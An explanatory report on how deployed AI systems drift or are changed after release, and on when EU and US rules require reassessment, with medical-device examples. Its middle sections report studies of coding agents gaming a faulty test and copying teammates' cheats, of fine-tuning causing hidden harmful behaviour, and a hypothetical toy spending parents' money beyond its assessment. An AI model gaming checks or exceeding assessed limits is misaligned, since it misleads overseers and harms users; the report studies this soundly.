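Trained models are more vulnerable to data drift than ordinary software, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator. Because a model is less accurate on inputs that were rare in its training data, its overall error rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. An assessment therefore has to specify the expected mix of inputs as well as their limits. In a nuclear plant, the mix might shift because operators start running the plant differently or a sensor slowly degrades. Developers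 can make a model more resilient by training it on a wider range of conditions, but it may then be less accurate in normal ones.

A change in who uses the example toy can more than double its error rate, even if the toy understands each age group as well as before. Suppose the toy mishears 2% of sentences from children aged six to eight and 10% from children aged three to five. Before release, the company tests it with recordings in which nine out of ten sentences come from the older group, and finds an error rate of 2.8%. The toy then becomes popular with younger children, who soon account for half of all sentences, and the error rate rises to 6%. Repeating the original test would still give 2.8%, because the recordings have the old mix of children.

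Concept drift would occur if a dangerous stunt spread through schools under the name of a harmless game. If a child asked a toy to play the game, agreeing would be a good answer before the stunt spread but a bad one afterwards.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* reports that studies of clinical prediction models have found that drift can significantly reduce their performance unless someone regularly recalibrates or revalidates them. Users may not notice the decline. Adelard warns that people who found a system reliable at first may keep trusting it after its performance falls.

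### The system adapts to its user

Most language models retain nothing from one request to the next. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, separate software has stored notes about that person and added them to the model's input. The notes affect the reply in much the same way as instructions do, except that nobody at the company has checked them. If the example toy's memory records that a child enjoys scary stories, that child may hear frightening ones while another child with the same toy and model does not.

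There is little evidence on how much memory affects safety. OpenAI reported that memory had made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that memory contributes to delusions, but they could not test this because they used temporary chats.

Some systems also keep training the model itself on data from everyday use. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how such a model will change. It would therefore limit continued training to applications where any future behaviour would be tolerable, which would rule out a toy that talks with young children.

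A model's behaviour can also change within one conversation. Each reply depends on everything before it, so as the conversation grows, the provider's safety instructions make up a smaller part of the input. This may be why the toys PIRG tested gave less cautious replies in longer conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's ordinary interface to track, turn by turn, how often two models suggested that a user with a delusion seek help. GPT-4o did so most often at the fourth turn and less and less after that. GPT-5 made few such suggestions at first and most of them near the end. Averaged over the whole conversation, the two models' rates were similar. A tester who stopped after four turns would have preferred GPT-4o, although GPT-5 did better later, when the user had persisted with the delusion for longer.

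These results indicate that safeguards don't have to weaken as a conversation continues, and that the provider has some control over whether they do. However, GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn. The study was small, and its human graders agreed with each other only moderately. Many real conversations last much longer than 20 turns.

### Other companies build on the model

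A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not get the safeguards of that firm's own product. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as it did through the API, even though OpenAI presented the two versions as equivalent. A toy company that had tested the model in ChatGPT would have judged it too favourably. A supplier can also add safeguards that the developer's own API lacks. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it supplies OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's API does not apply the same filter.

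A company can also fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that safety training adjusted earlier, so it can change behaviour unrelated to the task. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. Such answers can be rare. When Dickson repeated the experiment on nine other models, 0.68% of answers were harmful in this way, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. This is more worrying for an ordinary business, which has no reason to suspect its own data.

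Kaplan's experiments suggest that a company could test a fine-tuned model and still miss the damage that fine-tuning had done. He trained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B behaved worse as the harmful share increased. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons step by step before it answers, seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. But when Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same fine-tuned model also behaved worse as the harmful share rose. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A company that did so after its safety tests could release behaviour that the tests had not revealed. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in small models, so the experiments do not show how often this happens in practice.

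Tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a web search or a payment service, can make an application more capable without any change to the model's weights. Adelard classifies AI systems by autonomy. From least to most autonomous, they: supply information, give advice that a person must accept, take limited actions, or plan and carry out complex sequences of actions. A new tool can move an application up this scale in a day. Suppose the toy company let the example toy order new storybooks. A misheard sentence that previously led to an odd reply could now cost the parents money. The firm that trained the model might never learn of the new function, and its safety tests would not have covered it. Adelard adds that greater autonomy makes hazards harder to identify, because the system can combine its actions in many more ways.

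### AI systems influence one another

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, increasingly work in groups and read one another's work, so a fault in one agent may affect the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) investigated whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

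Every agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the team experiments, agents could also read a file of their teammates' code, where an automatic check marked each entry "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise.

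When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the proportion who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that any cheat, even a rejected one, provides a working method.

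In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the file was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who did not receive it. The instructions, not other agents, therefore caused the early cheating, which is another case of a small change in wording having a large effect.

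Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. He set one agent in each network to cheat every time. In the first round after its cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents cheated after three rounds. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had official approval. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of warned agents cheated when the file showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

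The habit of cheating weakened outside the conversation where an agent had picked it up. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. But when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. The models' weights never changed, so restarting the agents may remove much of the effect.

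The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The agents in 14 of the 17 experiments all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no honest program could pass all the tests. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. The experiments do show that testing an agent alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. A safety assessor who tested GPT-5.6 Luna by itself would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%.

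### Who can see and reverse a change?

A provider usually knows when it has changed its own model, but outsiders have to rely on what it discloses. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models through an API. Seven published numerical results from safety tests, but only two pointed out safety-related changes in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. Six had terms of use that prohibited or might prohibit independent benchmark tests. Better disclosure is technically possible, since Replicate, a company that runs models for others, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so anyone can check whether it has changed.

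A company that notices a change may be unable to undo it. If the toy company's rented model became more flattering, the company could go back to the old version only if the supplier still offered it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies check each new version against their own safety standards and refuse it if it fails. They can do this only if the supplier lets them decide when to switch. When the change is in the world rather than the model, there is no old version to restore, so the company has to adapt the product.

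| Change | Who can see it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | The provider; outsiders may detect different behaviour but rarely the cause | The provider; business customers only if the old version is still available |
| Change in the world | Anyone who monitors real use; a repeat of the original test may miss it | Nobody, but the provider can retrain the model or restrict its use |
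| Memory of a user | The provider, and users if they can read the stored notes | The provider, and users if they can delete the notes |
| Continued training | The provider, if it keeps testing the model | The provider, if it has kept an earlier version |
| Long conversation | The user, and the provider if it keeps transcripts | The user, by starting again; the provider can also limit the length |
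| Fine-tuning by another company | That company, and the original provider if it hosts the model | That company; the original provider can cut off access only if it hosts the model |
| New tools | The company that adds them | The same company, by removing them |
| Influence between agents | Whoever runs the shared workspace; no single company may see everything if the agents have different owners | Each operator can restart its own agents, but cheats left in shared files may influence them again |

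## When should a change trigger a new safety assessment?

Regulators need a rule for deciding which changes call for a new safety assessment. If the company behind the example toy repeated its whole assessment after every change, urgent safety fixes would reach children late, but if it never did, it would soon be relying on tests of a model that children no longer use. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains a general rule of this kind, although it does not apply yet.

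### The EU AI Act's rule

The rule covers only "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a sensitive use on the Act's list, such as ranking job applicants. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside body's assessment. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

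Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a later change counts as a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system is then legally new, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment even if the same customer keeps using it. If another company made the change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

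A change needs no new assessment if it was planned, or if it affects neither the system's compliance nor its purpose. In both cases, the provider must still keep its documentation up to date and monitor the system in use.

Article 43(4) also exempts pre-determined changes to systems that keep learning after release, provided that the provider ​described the changes in the technical documentation and assessed them in advance, along with their effect on performance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A new model that engineers train and install every month doesn't obviously fit that description. For such updates, the toy company would have to rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which excludes foreseen or planned changes to any high-risk system.

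The Act does not specify how detailed a plan for ordinary updates must be. "We will update the model every month" predicts that changes will happen, but not what they will do. A safer plan would also state what may change and how much performance may vary. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves room for more later updates.

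It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. The preamble refers to any change that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. The definition is not limited to harmful effects, so read literally, it could require a new assessment for an update that made the toy safer. Schnurr warns that a wide interpretation would discourage companies from improving their systems, and he favors leaving routine updates outside the rule. Apple and Microsoft, which would both benefit from that approach, were among the CERRE members that supported the series. But Schnurr's concern is reasonable, since a company that has to wait for an outside body may leave a known fault in place.

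An employer might use software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the employer starts using it to decide on promotions and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, Schnurr considers a substantial modification likely. It is much less clear whether the modification is substantial if the employer only retrains the software on the past year's applications, adjusts the scoring or uses it for more kinds of job. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on such cases.

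The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, allows a maker to reuse earlier test results in a new conformity assessment if the modification did not affect the aspects tested.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the definition in Article 3(23) or the exemption in Article 43(4). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Act's existing prohibitions and its duties for general-purpose models still apply.

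Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so if the company sells its first toy before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical toys afterwards. The Act's original preamble treats a "significant change" as much the same as a substantial modification. How an update to an older toy is classified could therefore decide whether the high-risk rules apply at all. This gives the company a reason to release the toy early and describe later changes as minor. An authority that disagreed might have no AI Act assessment of the original toy to compare with the new version.

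### Machines that learn

The European Union amendment treats machinery differently from toys. AI in machines will no longer fall directly under most of the Act's high-risk rules. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, a separate law that applies from January 2027. The new requirements must take effect by 2 August 2028 and reflect the provisions listed in the amendment, including those on risk management, human oversight and monitoring. Article 43 is not on the list, so machine makers will presumably follow the Machinery Regulation's own test for substantial modification.

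The Machinery Regulation's test is narrower than the AI Act's. An unplanned change triggers a new assessment only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs new protective measures as a result. But before sale, an outside body must assess any safety function with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning one that machine learning can alter. The maker's risk assessment must cover how the machine is likely to evolve and set limits for its safety functions. Neither the machine's learning nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard.

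A warehouse robot could therefore learn to recognise people more reliably, but could not learn to let them come dangerously close before it stops. An engineer can state the minimum distance in centimetres, but would find it much harder to set a similar limit on how frightening a toy's bedtime story may become.

### Six changes to the example toy

The example toy would not necessarily be high-risk. The 2026 amendment excludes AI that only provides assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A filter that blocks dangerous advice has a safety purpose, and the language model might qualify because a wrong answer about berries could poison a child. To be high-risk, the toy must also require an outside assessment. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines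 interpret this part of the test broadly.

Suppose that the toy is high-risk, that the new duties apply, and that the initial assessment covered monthly updates within stated test limits and a feature that remembers each child's favourite stories. The EU rule would classify six changes as follows.

| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly update stays within the stated test limits | No | The company planned the change and assessed its effects |
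| The toy remembers a child's favourite story | No | The initial assessment covered this memory |
| The supplier substitutes a different model, which refuses fewer dangerous requests | Yes | The change was outside the plan and weakens the control of risks |
| The company lets the toy order storybooks | Probably | The new function brings new risks and may need more human oversight |
| The company starts selling the toy as a companion for anxious children | Yes | The intended purpose has changed |
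| Younger children become the main users | No | Nobody has changed the system |

The shift to younger children could still make the assessment badly out of date. In the earlier example, the toy misheard sentences more than twice as often after the shift. But Article 3(23) covers only changes to the system, so the company would have to discover this problem through monitoring. Switching to a different model does trigger the rule, but the toy company may not know that its supplier has done so.

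If the company offered the same character on a website, the AI Act would probably require no new assessment for any of the first four changes. The website is not a regulated product and storytelling is not on the list of sensitive uses, so the chatbot would not be high-risk. It would also have no initial assessment to compare the changes against.

### Four kinds of trigger

The AI Act's rule depends on a declared range of permitted changes. Regulators could also require reassessment on fixed dates, when a system passes a capability threshold, or when monitoring produces a warning.

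The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, combines several of these triggers. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. A provider that signs it must send the AI Office an updated safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include a serious incident, a major change in how people use the model, and new capabilities from further training or added tools. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. The provider must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. These duties might apply to the supplier of the toy's language model, but not to the toy company.

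A declared range lets planned updates go ahead quickly, and the provider has to set the limits before it has a particular update to defend. But the provider can set limits only on what it thought to measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so the update that made GPT-4o more flattering might well have stayed within any range the company had declared.

A change within a declared range can also have effects on other systems that the range doesn't cover. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm about the patient afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the alarm system may become less reliable although nobody has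 altered it.

A capability threshold concentrates effort on large changes. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another firm's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, yet it can weaken a model's safeguards. A capability threshold would also have missed the failures of GPT-4o and Grok, because neither flattery nor antisemitic abuse required a new ability.

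Assessments on a fixed schedule happen even if nobody notices a change, so they can catch slow changes in the world, provided that the assessors update their tests as well as repeating them. Their weakness is that a faulty change can do harm before the next assessment. Grok's faulty update was live for only 16 hours, and the example toys would have about 360 million conversations between half-yearly assessments.

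Monitoring can detect a harmful effect whatever its cause, but only after some users have encountered it. Monitoring also misses harms that are very rare or that nobody records, and its alarm threshold is difficult to set. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a fixed threshold often works badly when the normal pattern of use is changing.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a monitoring system for robots that would respond differently to different causes. They define a certified region *B*, which contains all the states that the original assessment covered, and measure the distance from it to the robot's current state *S(t)*:

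Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance from the certified region is zero while the robot stays inside it. If the robot's behaviour moves too far outside, the operator restricts what it may do or has it reassessed. If the surroundings have changed instead, restricting the robot may not help, because the certified region no longer describes safe behaviour there. The robot then needs certification for the new conditions. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure the distance as a single number, so operators would have to track several indirect indicators. Eide and Holt report no tests of the system.

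A sensible arrangement for the example toy would combine these triggers. The company could release monthly updates within declared limits, but would reassess the toy before adding a tool or selling it for a new purpose. It would also monitor for changes it did not choose to make, and review the toy every year for anything the other triggers had missed.

### How small changes add up

A series of permitted updates can make a product much less safe. Suppose an AI toy refuses 97% of dangerous requests when it goes on sale, and the company may release any update that lowers this rate by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates that each use the full allowance would reduce the rate to 92%, so the toy would answer 8% of dangerous requests instead of 3%.

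Comparing each version with the original would catch this decline. If each version also had to stay within two points of the original 97%, the fifth update, at 94.5%, would fail. Larger differences are also easier to detect. In a test of 1,000 dangerous requests, a half-point drop means about five more wrong answers, which could easily be due to chance, while the fall from 97% to 92% means about 50 more.

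The company should still compare each version with its predecessor. Suppose one update raised the refusal rate to 99% and the next lowered it to 96%. The new rate would be within two points of the original version's, but the toy would be four times as likely to answer a dangerous request as it was before the second update.

The AI Act has no explicit rule for small changes that accumulate. Its definition of "substantial modification" refers to "a change", which suits judging one update at a time. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to companies' costs. For the toy company, the extra cost should be modest if it keeps the original test results, because it can run the same tests on the current version and compare the results.

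### Assessing only the difference

The *Blue Guide* allows earlier test results to be kept when an update changes only part of a system, since reassessing the rest may seem wasteful. This works well for an air fryer with a new handle, because the handle doesn't affect the wiring. It is much harder to know which behaviours an update to a trained model has left unchanged, as the fine-tuning experiments with insecure code showed.

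*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes a way to keep the difference between versions small enough to review. The model's weights stay fixed, and automatic updates may alter only its written instructions, its use of tools and the way its tasks fit together. Each update is then a readable edit with a recorded reason and test result. Before release, an edit must significantly reduce the kind of error that prompted it and break no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

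Akhtyamov tested this check in a simulation of software that flags a lender's customers for closer scrutiny. The flagging rules changed partway through, and a search program proposed edits to adapt the software. Over 90 runs, the check accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases set aside for auditing.

In a comparison, the software accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, and 309 of the edits it accepted were harmful. Reviewers in the simulation examined every flagged customer but only 5% of the others, so most of the visible errors were unnecessary flags. Edits that made the software flag fewer people therefore looked like improvements. In 49 of the 90 runs, the software ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. A toy company that judged updates only by parents' complaints could make a similar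 mistake, because parents may complain about a toy that refuses too often but never hear most of its dangerous answers.

The check rejected every edit, including the correct ones, when Akhtyamov kept the old rules as the standard of correctness, so a person still had to write the new standard. Under the most severe change to the rules, the 0.5% tolerance blocked the correct repair in half of the runs. Small losses could also accumulate, because the check compares each edit with the version in use. The simulation hardly tested this, since the check admitted fewer than two edits per run on average.

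The simulation used invented data and no language models, and the correct repair was always among the search program's options. It is good evidence that a broad test of each difference is safer than counting visible errors, but weak evidence about how the method would work on a chatbot. A readable edit can still have unexpected effects, as Grok's restored instructions did. The method also would not detect that a supplier had replaced the model without changing the instructions.

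### Agents that change while they run

All these methods work best when there is a definite update to assess. An AI agent's behaviour can change without an update, because the agent stores memories and finds new ways to combine its tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides such changes into three groups. If an agent chooses among tools that the provider listed and tested in advance, the original assessment covers its choice. If the agent keeps training its model on what happens in use, and the provider did not plan for this, the result may be a substantial modification. The hardest group is unexpected behaviour, such as a new use of a tool or a gradual shift caused by the agent's memory.

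Suppose the example toy can order storybooks, and its memory records that one child cheers up when a parcel arrives. The toy begins to order a book whenever the child sounds sad. The company has released no update, and each order is within the toy's permissions. But the toy is now spending the parents' money to manage the child's mood, and nobody has assessed that behaviour. Nannini and colleagues point out that the *Blue Guide*'s test for modified software assumes that the change is a separate event and that someone then supplies the altered product. That test is difficult to apply here because it would be hard to name the day the toy changed.

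Under one proposal, providers would save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and operating rules, and compare its behaviour with that in the original assessment. Differences beyond a set limit would trigger a review. The toy company could use these records to find out when the extra orders began and which memory prompted them. Without the records, it might not be able to tell a lasting change from the ordinary variation in a language model's replies.

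Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that, under current law, providers could not market high-risk agents in the EU if they could not trace how the agents' behaviour drifts. The amendment has since postponed the duties on which this conclusion rests. The argument is sound for a provider that cannot detect drift at all, since that provider cannot show that its original assessment still holds. It would go too far if it required providers to explain every odd reply. Nannini and colleagues also accept that reliable methods for evaluating drift in groups of agents do not yet exist, so some providers may be unable to comply.

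General-purpose agents may also take on high-risk tasks that no company chose for them. Schnurr gives the example of an office assistant that starts helping to select job applicants while pursuing a broader goal. Under the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. In this example no company has decided to change the purpose, and the Act does not clearly determine who is responsible.

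### What users can tell about an update

An update can be lawful and even beneficial but still mislead people who rely on the product. Suppose the example toy has always answered questions about illness by telling the child to ask a parent. After an update within the declared limits, it also gives simple advice about coughs and scraped knees. The advice is usually right, so the toy passes its tests. But parents who are used to the toy referring these questions to them have no reason to start checking its answers.

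Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot tell why the same input produces a different output after an update. The provider may have kept no usable record of the change, or the record may be in technical documents that users never see. Users may also receive an explanation they cannot understand or have no time to read, such as a doctor treating an emergency. The AI Act does not solve this problem, because it mainly determines when a system needs a new assessment. Many changes that do not require one can still affect how much someone should trust the system.

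If providers announced every update, users would soon ignore the messages. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that providers measure several aspects of a system over time, such as accuracy, security and how well people can oversee it, and combine the results into a few levels. A fall to a lower level would lead to a reassessment or another strong response. Within a level, the provider would notify users only of changes large enough to affect how they rely on the system, with different thresholds for different groups. The toy company's engineers might receive a full list of changes, while parents might be told only that the toy now gives simple health advice.

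The proposal lets each provider choose its own measurements and thresholds, and a provider may prefer not to draw attention to an unwelcome change. An average can also hide changes that matter to particular users. If the toy became better at understanding most children but worse at understanding those with a stammer, its overall accuracy could rise, and a notice based on that figure would not warn the parents of children who stammer.

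## What do medical devices and self-driving vehicles show?

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles have dealt with changing products for longer than the authorities that oversee toys or chatbots. Hospitals use software that checks scans for signs of disease, and its makers want to retrain it as they collect more images. Carmakers send new driving software to vehicles already on the road. Regulators in both fields now allow some changes without a new approval, and there is some evidence of how well this works.

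### Why freezing an algorithm does not keep it safe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. To change the device later, its maker generally has to file another submission. The easiest way to fit a trained model into this system is to "lock" it so that it stops learning before the FDA reviews it.

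In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way to authorise some models that adapt after release. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, replied that choosing between locked and adaptive models does not address the main risks. A locked model is still exposed to concept drift and to changes in the mix of patients. It can also be unstable, so that a small difference between two patients' data may produce very different results. Babic and colleagues therefore wanted regulators and makers to monitor systems continuously where doctors use them.

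In April 2020, a University of Michigan hospital switched off a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the arrival of Covid-19 patients had set off many false alerts. Locking the model against changes could not have prevented this, because the patients had changed.

Standard accuracy figures can hide this kind of decline. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, simulated a model that predicts patients' risk over 12 months while the condition gradually changes in frequency. The model remained equally good at ranking patients from low to high risk. Its calibration became much worse, however. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. Chakraborty measures the error at time *t* as the average gap between the predicted and the true probability:

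ECE(t) = E[ |P̂ₜ(Y=1|X) − P(Y=1|X,t)| ]

In the simulation, this error rose from 0.02 to 0.12. By then, a doctor who treats everyone above a 20% risk would be treating many of the wrong people, although the ranking score had hardly changed. The numbers are invented, so they show how a decline could go unnoticed but not how often it happens.

Babic and colleagues make a convincing case for monitoring, but locking is still useful. A lock would have protected ChatGPT users from the April 2025 update that made the chatbot's responses more flattering. Regulators need some control over deliberate changes and a way to detect unintended ones.

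### How a predetermined change control plan works

The FDA handles deliberate changes through predetermined change control plans. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and the agency authorises them together with the device. Congress has since written these plans into law. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from it still has to satisfy the underlying law.

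A plan has three parts. The **description of modifications** lists each change, the reason for it and how well the changed device should perform. It also states how often updates will happen, whether they will be installed automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, so an entry such as "improve the model" would not be enough.

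The **modification protocol** describes how the maker collects new data, retrains the model, and tests and releases each update. The maker must keep test data separate from training data and set the pass mark in advance. It should compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one, so that small losses in performance cannot add up unnoticed. If a change fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and does not release the change.

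In the **impact assessment**, the maker has to weigh the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others, because two updates that are harmless separately might interact.

The FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate the limits of a plan. One is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. After retraining, the maker discovers that the model can also predict an emergency before it begins. The maker may not advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard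 from the one in its protocol. This maker also needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change.

The purpose of the device must also stay the same. The maker of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could use a plan to extend it to more smartphones, but not to start offering it directly to patients. A maker that departs from its plan risks having the device seized or its sale stopped by a court.

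The FDA is willing to consider plans in which a device updates itself, and suggests that makers set firm boundaries for such updates. The EU AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes is based on a similar idea, but the FDA's guidance is much more specific about what a maker must write down, and an FDA official reads the plan before the device goes on sale.

### A plan for software that reads lung scans

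Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs. Doctors find the disease hard to distinguish from other lung diseases and sometimes have to remove a piece of lung to be sure. The software returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider this result alongside other evidence.

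The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 and cleared its change plan on 7 November 2025. According to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)* (2025), the plan permits three kinds of change: a different model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age or lung function. After any such change, the software must not perform worse than before by more than a stated margin.

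*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update, which added a second model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses the old version. The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

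Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The new version of the software had to have a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and it could be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old version on either measure.

| Measure | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 |
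|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | – | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | – | 82.5% | 84.5% |

In the full group, the new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, three more than before, and gave 26 false alarms instead of 29. To allow for chance, the researchers drew 3,000 random samples from the patients and calculated the difference between the versions in each. The plausible range for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. A loss of 1.2 points is well within the ten-point limit, so the update passed. Because the range includes zero, the test does not establish that the new version is better.

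The limits are loose. If sensitivity fell ten points from 41%, the software would find about a quarter fewer of the patients who have the disease and still be above the 30% minimum. The group of 300 also includes thick-slice scans, for which Fibresolve is not authorised. On the thin-slice scans it is meant for, the plausible range for the new version's specificity is 76% to 90%, so the true value could be below the 80% limit.

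Some of these weaknesses date from the original assessment. In FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency's reviewers disagreed with how the maker, Imvaria, had defined success. Both of Imvaria's comparisons favoured the software. It compared sensitivity with that of an expert panel working to strict criteria, which found only 13% of cases, and specificity with a fixed 80%, although the same panel had reached 96%. The FDA still saw a "small probable benefit" and authorised the software, partly because the disease is so difficult to diagnose. The change plan then kept the 80% limit.

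The FDA also noted that the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment, so it required a further study after release. The 2026 comparison reused those scans. This is a fair way to check whether an update has broken something that used to work, and it is much cheaper than a new clinical trial, but it cannot show whether either version works well on the scanners hospitals use today. A plan makes later changes quicker to approve, but the reliability of that approval depends on the test that the maker and regulator agreed on at the start.

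### How AI medical devices perform in use

Few makers have adopted these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), but it used a different set of devices.

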